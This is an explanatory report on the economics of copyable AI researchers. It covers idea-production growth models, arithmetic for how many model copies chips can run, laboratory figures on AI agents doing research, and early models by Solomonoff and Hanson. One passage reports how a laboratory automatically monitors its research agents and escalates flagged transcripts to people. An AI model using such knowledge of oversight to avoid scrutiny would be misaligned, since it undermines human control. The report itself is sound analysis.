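# Copyable AI researchers and a research workforce that grows with computing power

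## Why research depends on the number of researchers, and the argument that copying changes this

Progress in artificial intelligence (AI) comes from research, and people have so far done most of the thinking behind it. AI systems now do a growing part of that work, and a system that could do all of it would be building its own successors. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, held that this would be ordinary research and development. In a 2008 exchange with the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, published as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013), he argued that people have long used tools to make better tools, and that the bursts of mutual improvement soon run out. Open Philanthropy (2016), a grant-making foundation, recorded that he still used ordinary software development as his benchmark. One reply is that no ordinary firm can copy its researchers.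 A firm that wants twice as many must find, hire and train them, while a laboratory whose researchers are programs could run as many as its computers allow. If their research then made further copies cheaper to run, it would also increase the number of researchers.

The reply is persuasive only if the pace of research depends on the number of researchers. The argument from copying uses economists' standard account of this relationship almost unchanged.

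### Research labour and the three uses of computing power

Research labour is the thinking, designing, coding and judging that goes into research. People supply it, and AI researchers can too. An AI researcher here means any AI system that can do some or all of a human AI researcher's work. The term is broad, so it matters in each case how much of that work the system can do. A copy is one running instance of a trained model, working on its own task.

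AI research also uses computing power in three ways. Training compute is used to produce new models. Experiment compute is used to test ideas, for example by training two small models that differ in one detail and comparing them. Inference compute is used to run existing models, and it determines how many copies can work at once. A chip can serve any of these purposes, but only one at a time, so a laboratory that runs more AI researchers has fewer chips left to test their ideas.

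Outsiders know little about how laboratories split their computing power, and what they know comes mostly from estimates. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, cite an estimate that about 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, and about 90% into training that never directly shaped a released product. They found no data on the share that laboratories use to run AI researchers, which the size of a copied workforce depends on.

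Writers on AI often say "compute" without specifying which kind they mean, and this alone can lead them to different conclusions. In *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, Tadepalli (2026) restricts his model of automated research to inference compute. He warns that the model therefore does not cover whether a shortage of chips for training or experiments could hold back progress.

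Software efficiency is the amount of useful work that algorithms get from a given amount of computing power. Cunningham and colleagues report that the computing power needed to train a model to the level of GPT-2, an early OpenAI language model, fell by a factor of about 700 between 2019 and 2026. Efficiency in running models affects the size of a workforce more directly. If a new method halves the computing power each copy needs, the same chips can run twice as many copies. Tadepalli likens such gains to population growth among automated researchers.

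### The law of idea production

Many growth economists of the early 1990s assumed that a fixed number of researchers produces a fixed rate of growth. If a thousand people improve a technology by 5% a year, they can go on doing so for ever, and ten thousand people would improve it by 50% a year. Jones (1995), in *R & D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, objected that the history of the industrial countries contradicts this. Their research effort had grown enormously and their growth rates had not. He proposed a modified model, and most later work on AI progress starts from it. In symbols:

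dA/dt = δ · R^λ · A^(1−β)

The rate of progress is the product of a constant, research input raised to the power λ, and the technology level raised to the power 1 − β.

Here A is the level of technology, such as the number of transistors on a chip or the efficiency of software, and dA/dt is the rate at which it rises. R is research input, which one can think of as the number of researchers if the workforce is purely human. The constant δ (delta) only fixes the units.

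The duplication exponent is written λ (lambda). At λ = 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. When λ is below 1, some researchers repeat one another's work. At λ = 0.75, for example, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by a factor of about 1.7.

The other exponent, β (beta), measures how much harder ideas become to find as technology advances. If β = 0, the older assumption holds, and a fixed staff improves technology at a constant percentage rate indefinitely. If β = 1, the technology term drops out of the equation, so a fixed staff adds the same absolute amount every year, which is a shrinking percentage of a growing total. If β is above 1, the yearly additions themselves shrink.

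To see what this implies, divide both sides by A. The left side becomes the growth rate of technology, g, and the equation becomes

g = δ · R^λ / A^β

More researchers raise g, and the progress they have already made lowers it. For g to hold steady, the top and the bottom of the fraction must grow at the same rate. If the number of researchers grows at rate n, the top grows at λn, while the bottom grows at βg. Setting the two equal gives

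g = (λ/β) · n

The steady rate of progress is therefore λ/β times the growth rate of the research workforce, and does not depend on the workforce's size.

For example, if λ = 0.75 and β = 1.5 (values chosen for easy arithmetic, not taken from any estimate) and the number of researchers grows by 4% a year, technology improves by 2% a year and doubles about every 35 years. If the number of researchers then stops growing, the equation gives a technology growth rate of 2% / (1 + 0.03t) after t years. The rate falls to 1% after 33 years and to 0.5% after a century. With the number of researchers fixed, technology takes about 61 years to double and about another 172 to double again. It keeps improving, but its percentage growth rate falls toward zero.

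Suppose instead that the staff doubles overnight and then continues to grow at 4%. Technology growth jumps from 2% to about 3.4%, then sinks back towards 2%, leaving technology about 41% ahead of where it would otherwise have been. This is a problem for any simple version of the argument from copying, because adding a single large batch of AI researchers speeds up progress only temporarily. For fast growth to last, the number of copies must keep rising.

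### How fast the supply of human researchers grows

The best-known evidence that ideas become harder to find comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* by Bloom, Jones and colleagues (2017). They divided a technology's growth rate by the number of researchers working on it and called the result research productivity. If β were zero, this ratio would stay constant. They counted "effective" researchers by dividing research spending by the wage of university graduates, so less able researchers, who are paid less, count for less.

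The leading example in Bloom and colleagues' 2020 article in the *American Economic Review* is Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years, or grows by roughly 35% a year. That rate hardly changed between 1971 and 2014, while the effective number of researchers working to sustain it rose 18-fold. Research productivity therefore fell by a factor of 18, or 6.8% a year. The article uses 18 as its headline figure, but the estimate depends on whose research is counted, and ranges from 8 with the narrowest measure of the industry's research spending to 26 with the broadest.

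The same pattern turned up in most places where they looked, though at different speeds:

| Field and period | Research effort, change per year | Research productivity, change per year |
|---|---|---|
| Moore's law, 1971–2014 | +6.8% | −6.8% |
| United States economy, 1930s–2000s | +4.3% | −5.1% |
| New drugs approved, 1970–2014 | +6.0% | −3.5% |
| Heart disease mortality, 1968–2011 | +7.1% | −7.2% |
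| Cancer mortality, 1975–2006 | +8.5% | −5.1% |

Bloom and colleagues measure research effort on the two diseases by the number of published clinical trials, which is a cruder measure than spending. Cancer research also became more productive for about a decade before its productivity fell, so ideas need not become harder to find at a steady rate. Bloom and colleagues' main concern about their method is that they may have missed research spending in the early years, which would exaggerate the later rise in effort. For semiconductors, they tried to guard against this by counting firms that are now less prominent, such as Fairchild. Intel accounted for only 0.4% of the industry's research spending in 1971.

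Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, a short commentary on the paper, questions the word "harder". Chips had become some 32 million times as dense since the early 1970s, and the commentary sees no reason for surprise that going from 32 million to 64 million takes about 25 times as many researchers as the first doubling did. The objection to the word is fair, but the law shows that little depends on it. If the chip industry was growing steadily, density growth of 35% and effort growth of 6.8% put λ/β at about 5. With λ set to 1, as Bloom and colleagues assume for simplicity, β is about 0.2 and the power on existing technology is about 0.8. Engineers with modern chips and tools made vastly larger absolute gains than their predecessors, but not quite large enough for a fixed number of engineers to maintain the same percentage growth. Extra research can therefore still produce large gains in a technology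 whose research productivity is falling. Whether progress speeds up with a workforce of copies depends on how λ compares with β, so knowing only that β is above zero does little to answer that question.

For human researchers, however, any β above zero makes their growth rate the limit. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) draws on the same work by Bloom and colleagues and puts the growth of effective human researchers at no more than 4% a year, slightly below the American average in the table. World population grows at about 1% a year, a rate that is falling. The research workforce can outgrow the population only while a rising share of people goes into research. If the workforce grows at 4% a year and the population at 1%, that share doubles about every 24 years, which cannot continue indefinitely.

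In a later paper, *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, Jones concludes that growth in income per person ultimately depends on population growth. He adds that this is far from an accurate description of the last 75 years in the United States, when much of the growth came from other sources. The population limit therefore describes the model's long-run result better than it describes recent experience.

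A single laboratory can grow quickly even if the world's supply of researchers does not, because it can recruit from universities, other technology firms and its rivals. Cunningham and colleagues report estimates that total staff at the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, and that OpenAI and Anthropic grew at a similar pace from 2022 to 2024. These rates are far above 4%, but they count all employees, and nobody outside the companies knows how many of them do research.

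Such growth has a limit. A company of 3,000 people that doubled its staff every year would, after 22 years, employ more people than are now alive, and it would run out of suitable candidates long before that. But the limit may be some way off, and until then slow growth in the world's research workforce does not constrain the laboratory. Fast hiring also makes recent AI progress harder to interpret, because some of its speed came from talented people moving rapidly into the field. Once that movement slows, the law implies slower progress unless another source of research labour takes over.

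### The argument from copying

People were once part of a loop like the one the argument describes. *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?* (Davidson, 2021) reviews models in which, for most of history, more ideas led to more output, more output fed more people, and more people had more ideas. World output did grow at an increasing rate over the last 10,000 years, although the early figures are open to doubt. In the figures Davidson cites, annual growth took thousands of years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, then a few hundred years to reach 3%.

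This loop broke from about 1880, when people in the richest countries began responding to higher incomes by having fewer children, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. More output then no longer led to more researchers. Since about 1900, income per person in the leading economies has grown at a roughly constant 2% a year. Davidson suggests that AI systems able to replace human labour in both production and research could restore the loop, because more output would pay for more AI systems. He judged growth above 30% a year by 2100 plausible but far from certain. The fit with historical data gives the idea some support, though there is only one world history to test it on, and the data for most of that history are poor.

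Davidson's loop passes through the whole economy, since somebody must build the computers on which the additional AI systems run. The argument from copying adds a shorter route. Research on software lets the existing computers run more copies, with no new factory and no rise in national income. This is a case of input feedback, in which the output of research enlarges the supply of research labour. Laid out step by step, the argument has six premises:

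1. Human research labour grows slowly.
2. A laboratory can copy an AI researcher for the cost of running the copy.
3. More copies give more research.
4. That research raises the number of copies that the laboratory can run.
5. The number of copies rises fast enough to outpace the growing difficulty of ideas.
6. Ordinary firms have no such loop.

The claim that the human research workforce grows slowly is well supported for the world as a whole but currently false for individual laboratories. The argument uses this slow growth as the baseline for comparison with copying. MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that efficiency improvements and more chips for inference could together increase the number of AI systems of a given ability about 25-fold a year. They describe this as 600 times faster than the growth of human research labour, because an increase of 2,400% a year is 600 times an increase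 of 4%. This ratio overstates the difference because annual percentages include a year's compounding, which exaggerates very fast growth. Measured as continuous rates, the gap is about 80-fold. That is still an enormous difference, if the trends hold until AI systems can do the work of human researchers and if additional copies contribute as much to research as additional people.

The second of those conditions hides a problem with the law itself. The law treats research input as a single quantity, so enough weak researchers always add up to a strong one. Tadepalli objects that, under the law, some number of first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. He finds this implausible, and the same doubt applies to a very large number of mediocre copies. If an AI system can do only half of a researcher's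 tasks, running a million copies does not make it a full researcher. Copying does avoid repeated training, since each new human researcher needs decades of upbringing and education, while a laboratory can train a model once and run it many times. However, every copy uses computing power for as long as it works.

Early versions of the argument tended to overlook that new ideas get harder to find. Cunningham and colleagues quote the mathematician I. J. Good, who wrote in 1965 that a machine more intelligent than any person could design still better machines, and that an "intelligence explosion" would then "unquestionably" follow. It might not follow even if AI systems do all the research, because each round of improvement may add fewer new copies than the next round requires, and progress then slows. MacAskill and Moorhouse give an example: a first generation of automated researchers doubles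 the performance of the next, that generation manages only a factor of 1.5, and the improvement fades almost immediately.

Hanson's objection applies most directly to the argument's comparison with ordinary firms. Many ordinary products help to improve their successors, so the premise is false in its bluntest form. MacAskill and Moorhouse give the example of the Xerox 914, the first successful plain-paper photocopier, which went on sale in 1959. It saved researchers trips to the library, including those at Xerox who were working on the next photocopier. The effect was tiny and ended almost at once, because the machine gave each researcher a slight, one-time increase in productivity and did not add to the number of researchers.

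Revenue creates a stronger loop. A firm with a better product earns more, hires more researchers and improves the product further. AI companies do this now, and they buy chips in the same way. But a firm's discoveries don't increase the supply of people it can hire, and the more it hires, the more it must offer to attract the next recruit. A laboratory that expands its AI workforce by buying chips faces much the same limits, since other companies make the chips and rival laboratories bid for them. Software efficiency differs because a laboratory whose AI copies find a way to run on half the computing power can double its research staff without hiring anyone or buying more chips.

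## What a copy of an AI researcher is and how many can run at once

The number of copies a laboratory can run at once depends on how much computing power each one needs, so halving that requirement would double the research staff. Simple arithmetic puts the number in the millions for a large laboratory. It is much harder to estimate how many human researchers those copies would replace.

### What counts as a copy

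Two copies of the same model start with identical skills, but each has its own task and its own context, which is the text it has read and written so far and can still use. One copy may be fixing a training program while the other reads the results of an experiment.

Running a copy faster increases its output but not the number of copies. AI systems read and write text in tokens, pieces of text that average about three quarters of a word. One instance that writes 500 tokens a second produces as much text as ten instances that write 50 each, but it follows a single line of thought, while the ten can each follow a different one.

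A more able model does not increase the number of copies that can run, and a larger number of weaker copies may not make up for their lower ability. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* gives the example of a 1999 chess game in which Garry Kasparov, then the world's strongest player, beat a team of tens of thousands of people who voted on each move after four world-class players had suggested options.

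An AI researcher also differs from a software tool such as a compiler, which performs one fixed operation, translating a programmer's code into instructions for the machine. An AI researcher receives a goal in ordinary language and chooses the steps. The boundary is gradual, because the same model can finish a line of code for one person and carry out days of work for another. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* describes a scale of how independently AI works, from Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, it completes most of the task from a brief instruction while a person supervises, and at level 5 nobody is involved. An instance at the lower levels is closer to a tool, so counting every running instance as a full researcher overstates the workforce.

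### Why copies are cheap once the model exists

Training sets a model's parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds. A laboratory can store them in a file and load them onto as many chips as it has. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to the AI 2027 scenario of very fast AI progress, estimates that OpenAI's main training run in 2024 took about 3 × 10^26 operations, or four months on 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips. Once such a run ends, the same chips can run the finished model. Training costs the same whether the laboratory runs one copy or a million, and each copy adds only the inference compute it uses. The laboratory pays for training again when it wants a better model.

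Even an experienced new employee needs weeks or months to learn a project. A copy has its general skills from training, but it usually has to get its knowledge of a particular project from its context, unless the laboratory has trained the model on its internal code and documents. The laboratory can copy that context too. It can give a thousand copies the same notes, or save the context of one copy that has worked on a problem for days and start a hundred others from that point, which no firm can do with an experienced engineer.

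Copies have the model's blind spots as well as its skills, which is one reason their work may overlap. A discovery by one copy also doesn't reach the others automatically. A person or program has to pass on that copy's notes or add them to the training data for the next model.

### The counting formula

The number of copies equals the usable inference computing power divided by the computing power that one copy needs at its working speed:

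N = (C · s · u) / (2 · P · v)

C is the number of chips, s is the number of operations each chip can perform per second, and u is the fraction of that capacity the laboratory uses. The denominator describes one copy. P is the number of active parameters, which are those the model uses for a given token; many large models use only some of their parameters at a time. Each active parameter requires about two operations per token, a multiplication and an addition. v is the copy's speed in tokens per second.

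Take these inputs, chosen for illustration:

- 100,000 chips
- 10^15 operations per second per chip, about the speed of an H100
- 30% use of that capacity
- 10^11 active parameters
- 50 tokens per second for each copy

The chips supply 100,000 × 10^15 × 0.3 = 3 × 10^19 useful operations a second. One copy needs 2 × 10^11 × 50 = 10^13 operations a second, so the chips can run 3 million copies at once.

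Changing any input changes the number of copies proportionally. At 5% utilization, the same chips run 500,000 copies. With ten times as many active parameters instead, they run 300,000, and with both changes they run 50,000.

The formula leaves out memory. To write a token, a chip must read the model's parameters and the copy's context from its memory, and this often takes longer than the arithmetic. Copies that run together can share one reading of the parameters, but each has its own context. Suppose each chip has 90 gigabytes of memory and can read 3.6 terabytes a second, the values Dean uses for an H100. If parameters fill half the memory and each context takes 5 gigabytes, each chip has room for nine copies, or 900,000 in all. Reading the full 90 gigabytes takes a fortieth of a second, so each copy can write at most 40 tokens a second.

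Slow memory thus cuts the count by more than two thirds, and the chips perform only about 7% of the operations they could. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy* uses a range of 5% to 30% for this fraction, based partly on estimates for two published models. A count that starts from a low fraction already allows for slow memory, so correcting it for memory would count that limit twice.

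### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

Because memory is limited, a laboratory must also choose between running more copies and running them faster. Dean calculates this trade-off for 1,000 specialised chips of a kind he expects in 2027, running a model with 10^13 parameters. Fitting as many copies as possible into each chip's memory gives 440 copies per chip, or 440,000 in total, each running at 45 tokens a second. Spreading each instance of the model over ten chips and running only ten copies on it gives 1,000 copies, each running at 1,350 tokens a second.

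The fast copies run 30 times as quickly, but 440 times fewer can run at once. Total output falls from about 20 million tokens a second to 1.35 million because each reading of the parameters now serves ten copies instead of 440. Dean's larger number of copies also depends on storing each copy's context compactly. It implies about 25 gigabytes per copy, while a model with the dimensions he gives would need roughly ten times as much if it stored its context uncompressed.

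A laboratory may still accept the loss, because some work can't be divided among copies. If a problem takes 10 million tokens of reasoning and each step depends on the one before, a slow copy needs two and a half days and a fast one about two hours. Adding more slow copies doesn't shorten that time. Speed matters less when a copy spends most of its time waiting for an experiment to finish.

Dean assumes that laboratories will value the number of copies and their speed about equally in 2027, and expects them to favour speed more in 2028 as additional copies contribute less. Some chips may make it cheaper to run copies at high speed. According to his figures, Cerebras's WSE-3, a chip the size of a whole silicon wafer, reads its memory almost 6,000 times as fast as an H100. But its memory holds only 44 gigabytes, and the chip costs $2–3 million, compared with about $40,000 for an H100.

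### From copies to researcher-equivalents

A researcher-equivalent is the amount of work one full-time human researcher does in a given period. Most calculations count only the tasks a model can already do and leave out those that still need a person.

A copy can run for 24 hours a day, against a person's eight, but how much it gets done in that time is less certain. Epoch AI used two methods to estimate how many tokens equal a human working day. The first assumes that people think at about 380 words a minute, which makes an eight-hour day worth 240,000 tokens. The second uses software tasks that METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, had given to both people and models. On tasks that take a person an hour, OpenAI's GPT-5 typically used between 100,000 and 1 million tokens. At that rate, eight hours of human work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, or 3 to 33 times the first estimate.

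Long reasoning causes much of this difference, and it may matter most at the beginning. If a model first reaches expert level by reasoning at great length about every problem, each researcher-equivalent needs a lot of computation, so a laboratory can run few at once. The number grows as later models reach the same results with less computation.

Some attempts also fail. If half succeed and the laboratory can recognise the failures, each useful result takes two attempts on average. The success rate falls as tasks get longer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites METR's finding that Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 Anthropic model, could handle tasks of at least 16 hours. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person would need, and counts a model as able to handle tasks of that length if it succeeds half the time.

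In the worked example, the 900,000 copies each write about 3.5 million tokens in 24 hours. If a human day's work takes 2.5 million tokens and half the attempts succeed, the copies amount to about 620,000 researcher-equivalents. The table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Base value | New value | Researcher-equivalents |
|---|---|---|---|
| No change | – | – | 620,000 |
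| Tokens per human working day | 2.5 million | 240,000 | 6.5 million |
| Tokens per human working day | 2.5 million | 8 million | 190,000 |
| Success rate | 50% | 10% | 120,000 |
| Memory for each context | 5 gigabytes | 25 gigabytes | 120,000 |
| Share of the chips running research copies | 100% | 6% | 37,000 |
| Human checking of results | None | 1,000 reviewers, 6 minutes per day's work | 80,000 |

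With all the less favourable values combined, the same 100,000 chips support fewer than 500 researcher-equivalents, even without human checking. One can therefore infer little about the size of the workforce from the number of copies without knowing how efficiently they work.

The last row differs from the others because adding chips does not raise the limit. A thousand reviewers working eight hours a day provide 8,000 hours of review. If a day's worth of output takes six minutes to check, they can approve 80,000 days' worth each day, however many copies are running.

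Laboratories already face this limit. The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* reports that human code review has become the bottleneck at Anthropic. In a summary of OpenAI's September 2026 report on its own use of AI, the investor Tunguz writes that over half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours still needed human help. He also writes that spending on computing power rose 40-fold while the hours of work it bought only tripled.

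The need for supervision can fall, though. In Anthropic data that The Greek Courier republished in *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), human interventions fell from 5.4 per session in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on the hardest internal tasks doubled. AI systems can also do some of the checking themselves, if the laboratory trusts them to.

### Published estimates

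Epoch AI estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could deploy with the hardware it had in 2025. It put the company's inference compute at the equivalent of 480,000 H100 chips, then divided this by the computing power GPT-5 probably needs per token, assuming 50 to 300 billion active parameters. As a check, it also estimated output from the number of messages ChatGPT handles. Combining the two methods gave about 19 trillion tokens a day.

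That makes 80 million workers if each produces 240,000 tokens a day, and 2.4 to 24 million at the METR-based rate. Epoch AI combined the two estimates into a median of 7 million, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million. An older method divides the available computing power by an estimate of the human brain's, and gives about 100,000 workers. The median is 70 times that number, although the article puts the gap at about 500 times.

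Milkweed's *Compute as People* uses prices to estimate that half an hour on an H100 replaces an hour of expert labour, again only on tasks that models already solve. At that rate, Epoch AI's 480,000 chips would do the work of about 2.9 million people working eight-hour days. This is close to the earlier estimate, given the uncertainty, but both calculations rely on model performance on well-defined tasks, and much of research is not well defined.

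*Counting AGIs* puts the number of human researchers behind recent AI progress between thousands and tens of thousands. Even the low end of Epoch AI's interval is far higher, so an AI system able to do the whole job would immediately enlarge the research workforce. Running the 7 million, however, would use all of OpenAI's inference compute, leaving none for its customers.

Dean forecasts that the leading company will use only 6% of its computing power for research copies. He expects 300,000 copies to be running in early 2027, each writing 230 tokens a second, and 600,000 at the end of the year, each writing 430, although his summary gives about 1 million for the later date. He calls his division of computing power a best guess, and it depends on the very fast progress that the scenario assumes. *On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)* (Hyperdimensional, 2026) gives similar numbers, with the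 effective workforces of the leading laboratories growing from a few thousand to hundreds of thousands within a year or two.

The number of copies in Dean's scenario only doubles during 2027, whereas MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate growth of at least 25-fold a year. Much of the difference comes from how they treat better software. In Dean's scenario, it mostly makes the copies more capable, taking them from the level of a median human researcher to far beyond any person. MacAskill and Moorhouse hold ability fixed and turn all the gains into more copies. They multiply a 10-fold yearly gain in the efficiency of running models by a 2.5-fold yearly increase in inference compute. Including Anthropic's informal estimate of a 3-fold gain from improvements made after the main training would raise their estimate from 25-fold to 75-fold.

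The 10-fold gain is the weaker of the two factors. MacAskill and Moorhouse base it on prices. Using GPT-3.5 cost $20 per million tokens in late 2022, and by early 2025 a model with a better score on a broad knowledge test cost about $0.04. But prices also fall when chips get cheaper or sellers accept lower profits, and neither change reduces the amount of computation a model needs.

Their second argument is that every doubling of effective training compute (training compute adjusted for better algorithms) roughly halves the cost of running a model of given ability. In a footnote, they describe a less favourable relationship, in which halving the running cost takes four times the effective training compute. The 10-fold yearly growth they report in effective training compute would then make models only about 3.2 times cheaper to run, and the number of copies would grow about 8-fold a year,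 a third of the headline figure.

MacAskill and Moorhouse express the result as "AI research effort", measured by the number of remote human researchers who would make the same contribution. They assume that this contribution grows in proportion to the number of copies, but acknowledge that this is open to disagreement.

### Research copies against paying customers

A laboratory could use the chips that run research copies to serve customers instead. Epoch AI uses a price of $10 per million output tokens. At that price, the 900,000 copies in the worked example would produce about $31 million worth of text a day, or $11 billion a year. That is roughly $18,000 a year for each of the 620,000 researcher-equivalents, far less than a human researcher costs. But the laboratory gives up the income now, and the research may pay off only later or not at all.

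The sum assumes that customers would buy all those tokens at that price, which they may well do. In a May 2026 newsletter listed in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Luke Emberson and Jaime Sevilla estimated that demand for tokens was growing much faster than the supply of inference compute. When chips are scarce, prices tend to rise, and every research copy then costs more in lost sales.

Dean expects the leading company to devote a growing share of its computing power to research. He forecasts that customers' share will fall from 33% in 2024 to 13% at the end of 2027, while the share for research copies rises from 1% to 6%. He caps the copies' share at 6% because a larger one would leave too few chips for experiments. His figure for 2025 is 3%. If OpenAI had limited research copies to 3% of its chips, Epoch AI's median estimate of 7 million workers would have fallen to about 480,000.

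A laboratory can put off choosing between serving customers and running research copies by buying or renting more chips. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* notes that much of the world's AI hardware serves other users, and that OpenAI and Anthropic may take over a larger share. But customers' payments help fund those chips, so cutting sales to run more research copies now can leave the laboratory with fewer copies later.

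The companies settle these questions internally. Hyperdimensional describes the allocation of computing power as a bureaucratic and political process that is likely to be much harder to automate than coding. Outside the companies, Epoch AI began publishing estimates in September 2026 of how much computing power five of the largest developers use for research, training and inference (*Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer*, 2026).

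### What laboratories report

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (September 2026) proposed regular public figures on how much AI research is done by AI systems. Mint reports that Anthropic published a count of about 30,000 agents (AI systems that carry out tasks in many steps) doing research and engineering work at any one time in August on the company's most-used internal platform. The total may be higher because the count covers only that platform.

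By Anthropic's own rating, its model Claude led 26% of the company's AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. "Led" means that Claude did most of each task while a person supervised. Claude did not work fully autonomously in any of the areas the company measured, so the agents were not 30,000 independent researchers.

The count is also a poor measure of how busy each agent was, because an agent waiting for a program to finish counts the same as one writing without a pause. Raj, in *AI is now building AI*, reports that Anthropic analysed more than 1 billion agent decisions from August. If those were nearly all the decisions made that month, each of the 30,000 agents made about one every 80 seconds on average.

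Most checks on the agents' conduct were automatic. The monitoring system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further review and passed about 50 of the most serious to people. This monitoring checks for harmful behaviour, so someone still has to judge whether the research is any good.

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best outside evidence on what the agents contribute. METR spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic's models were improving on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed around 80% of the acceleration to the use of AI, with great uncertainty. Before publication, Anthropic removed most of the evidence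 that METR had found most informative, so readers have to rely heavily on METR's judgement.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher figures. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, those using the most capable internal model estimated that they were about 12 times as productive as without AI. METR considered these estimates very weak evidence, because people gave them little thought and because one person's gain in speed does not carry over to the whole company. It also found that the staff used the models mainly as assistants.

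The company's progress roughly doubled. If each of the 30,000 agents had done a full researcher's work, the research workforce of a company with a few thousand employees would have grown several times over. Each agent may have done far less than a person, or much of the agents' work may have overlapped or had to wait for experiments. We can't tell which from the number of agents running.

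## Early models of a copied workforce: Hanson and Shulman, 1998 to 2008

The first people to model a copied workforce assumed machines as capable as human experts and asked what would happen once the machines' owners could copy them. They therefore didn't have to guess how much of a person's work each copy does, as anyone counting AI researchers today has to.

### Good's better designs and Solomonoff's duplicates

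Good's early argument for an explosion relied on better machines. In *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence* (1962), he imagined teaching an intelligent machine how it was built and asking it to design a cheaper and larger successor, after which science would develop explosively. He expected several such machines to link so closely that they would act as one, and did not work out what a growing number of them would do. *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), where he predicted an "intelligence explosion", relies on the same idea.

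Ray Solomonoff, another early AI theorist, came much closer to the argument from copying. Solomonoff (1985), in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*, pointed out that training the first very intelligent machine would cost a great deal and training the next very little, because its owner could transfer the contents of its memory. Ten thousand duplicates would roughly match the world's computer scientists, and he thought people could build that many in not much more than ten years. He described what would happen next with two equations:

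dc/dt = R · x

d(ln x)/dt = A · c

Here c is the size of the research community, counting both people and machines, and it starts at 1. R is yearly spending on machines, and x is the computing power that a dollar buys. Solomonoff chose the constant A so that the original community alone would double x every four years. The community grows faster as computing power gets cheaper (the first equation), and a larger community lowers the price of computing power faster (the second).

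With any spending at all, c reaches infinity in a finite time. Solomonoff calculated that this takes 4.6 years if a year's spending would buy, at starting prices, as much research capacity as the whole human community has. With a tenth of that spending it takes 11.1 years, and with a hundredth it takes 21.5. He took the infinity as a sign that the equations stop holding, and expected the research community to grow at least a hundredfold in about 11 years. But he built the acceleration into his second equation, which assumes that a fixed staff improves computers by the same percentage every year forever. Jones rejected that assumption ten years later.

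### Hanson's growth model

When Hanson and Shulman argued about copied workers in 2008, they used brain emulation as their example, while Yudkowsky argued mostly from AI systems that rewrite their own algorithms. A brain emulation is a computer simulation of a particular person's brain, built by scanning its neurons and their connections. If the scan and the simulation are accurate enough, the emulation can do any mental work the person could. Nobody has emulated a human brain, but the idea is convenient for an economist because we know the emulation's abilities in advance. An emulation of a good engineer would be equally good at engineering, so the economist does not have to work out how many mediocre copies add up to an able researcher.

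Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, put workers of this kind into a standard growth model. The paper was circulating by October 1998, when he was at the University of California, Berkeley. It covers any machine that can take over a human job, with brain emulation as one route to it. The model starts from an equation for the economy's output:

Y = T · L^a · K^b · M^c

T is the general level of technology, L is labour, M is ordinary computers, and K is all other capital, from factories to education. Labour includes people and the machines that can replace them. The exponents a, b and c measure how strongly output depends on each input. They add up to less than 1, so doubling all three inputs less than doubles output. Hanson chose this to keep growth from accelerating without limit.

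He also assumes that technology improves and computer prices fall at rates fixed outside the model, regardless of how many workers there are. The human population grows at a fixed rate too. Capital never wears out and is usable as soon as someone pays for it, and investors can add machine workers as fast as demand requires.

At first a machine worker costs more than it could earn, so nobody builds one. Ordinary computers make people's work more valuable, and wages rise with output per person. Once machine workers can earn back their cost, investors keep building them until a human worker earns no more than a machine. From then on, wages fall as fast as computer prices. Wages could fall below what a person needs to live on, although people who own capital could still grow richer.

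The growth rate of output, G, has a different formula in each phase:

G = (g + a·n + c·p) / (1 − b − c), before machines replace workers

G = (g + (a + c)·p) / (1 − a − b − c), afterwards

Hanson sets a = 0.25, b = 0.5 and c = 0.02, with technology improving at a rate g of 1% a year and the human population growing at a rate n of 1.5%. Computer prices halve every two years, so the rate p at which they fall is about 34.7% a year. The first formula gives 2.07% / 0.48, or 4.3% a year, so output doubles every 16 years. The second gives 10.36% / 0.23, or 45% a year, so output doubles every 18 months.

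The second formula no longer includes human population growth, and the supply of labour now grows as computer prices fall. The number of workers has to grow faster than output, because each worker earns less every year while labour as a whole keeps its share of income. At Hanson's values, the number of workers grows by about 80% a year.

The tenfold jump holds under several changes to the model. If people keep some jobs because customers want to be served by a human, and these jobs are worth a fifth of labour's former share, output doubles every 27 months. The change can also be gradual. In a version where machines take over one type of job at a time, they could go from 25% of job types to 75% in four years. That example assumes that people's advantage over machines is only three times as large in the harder of those jobs as in the easier ones, and that output per person is already growing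 by 22% a year.

In one version of Hanson's model, technology improves with accumulated production instead of being set from outside. Moving less than one percentage point of output from human labour's share to computers' share cuts the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. Moving a full point removes the steady solution, and growth accelerates without limit. I take this less as a forecast than as a sign that those parameter values are close to the point where growth runs away, because ordinary computers could take over that much work without being intelligent. Hanson preferred the more conservative version.

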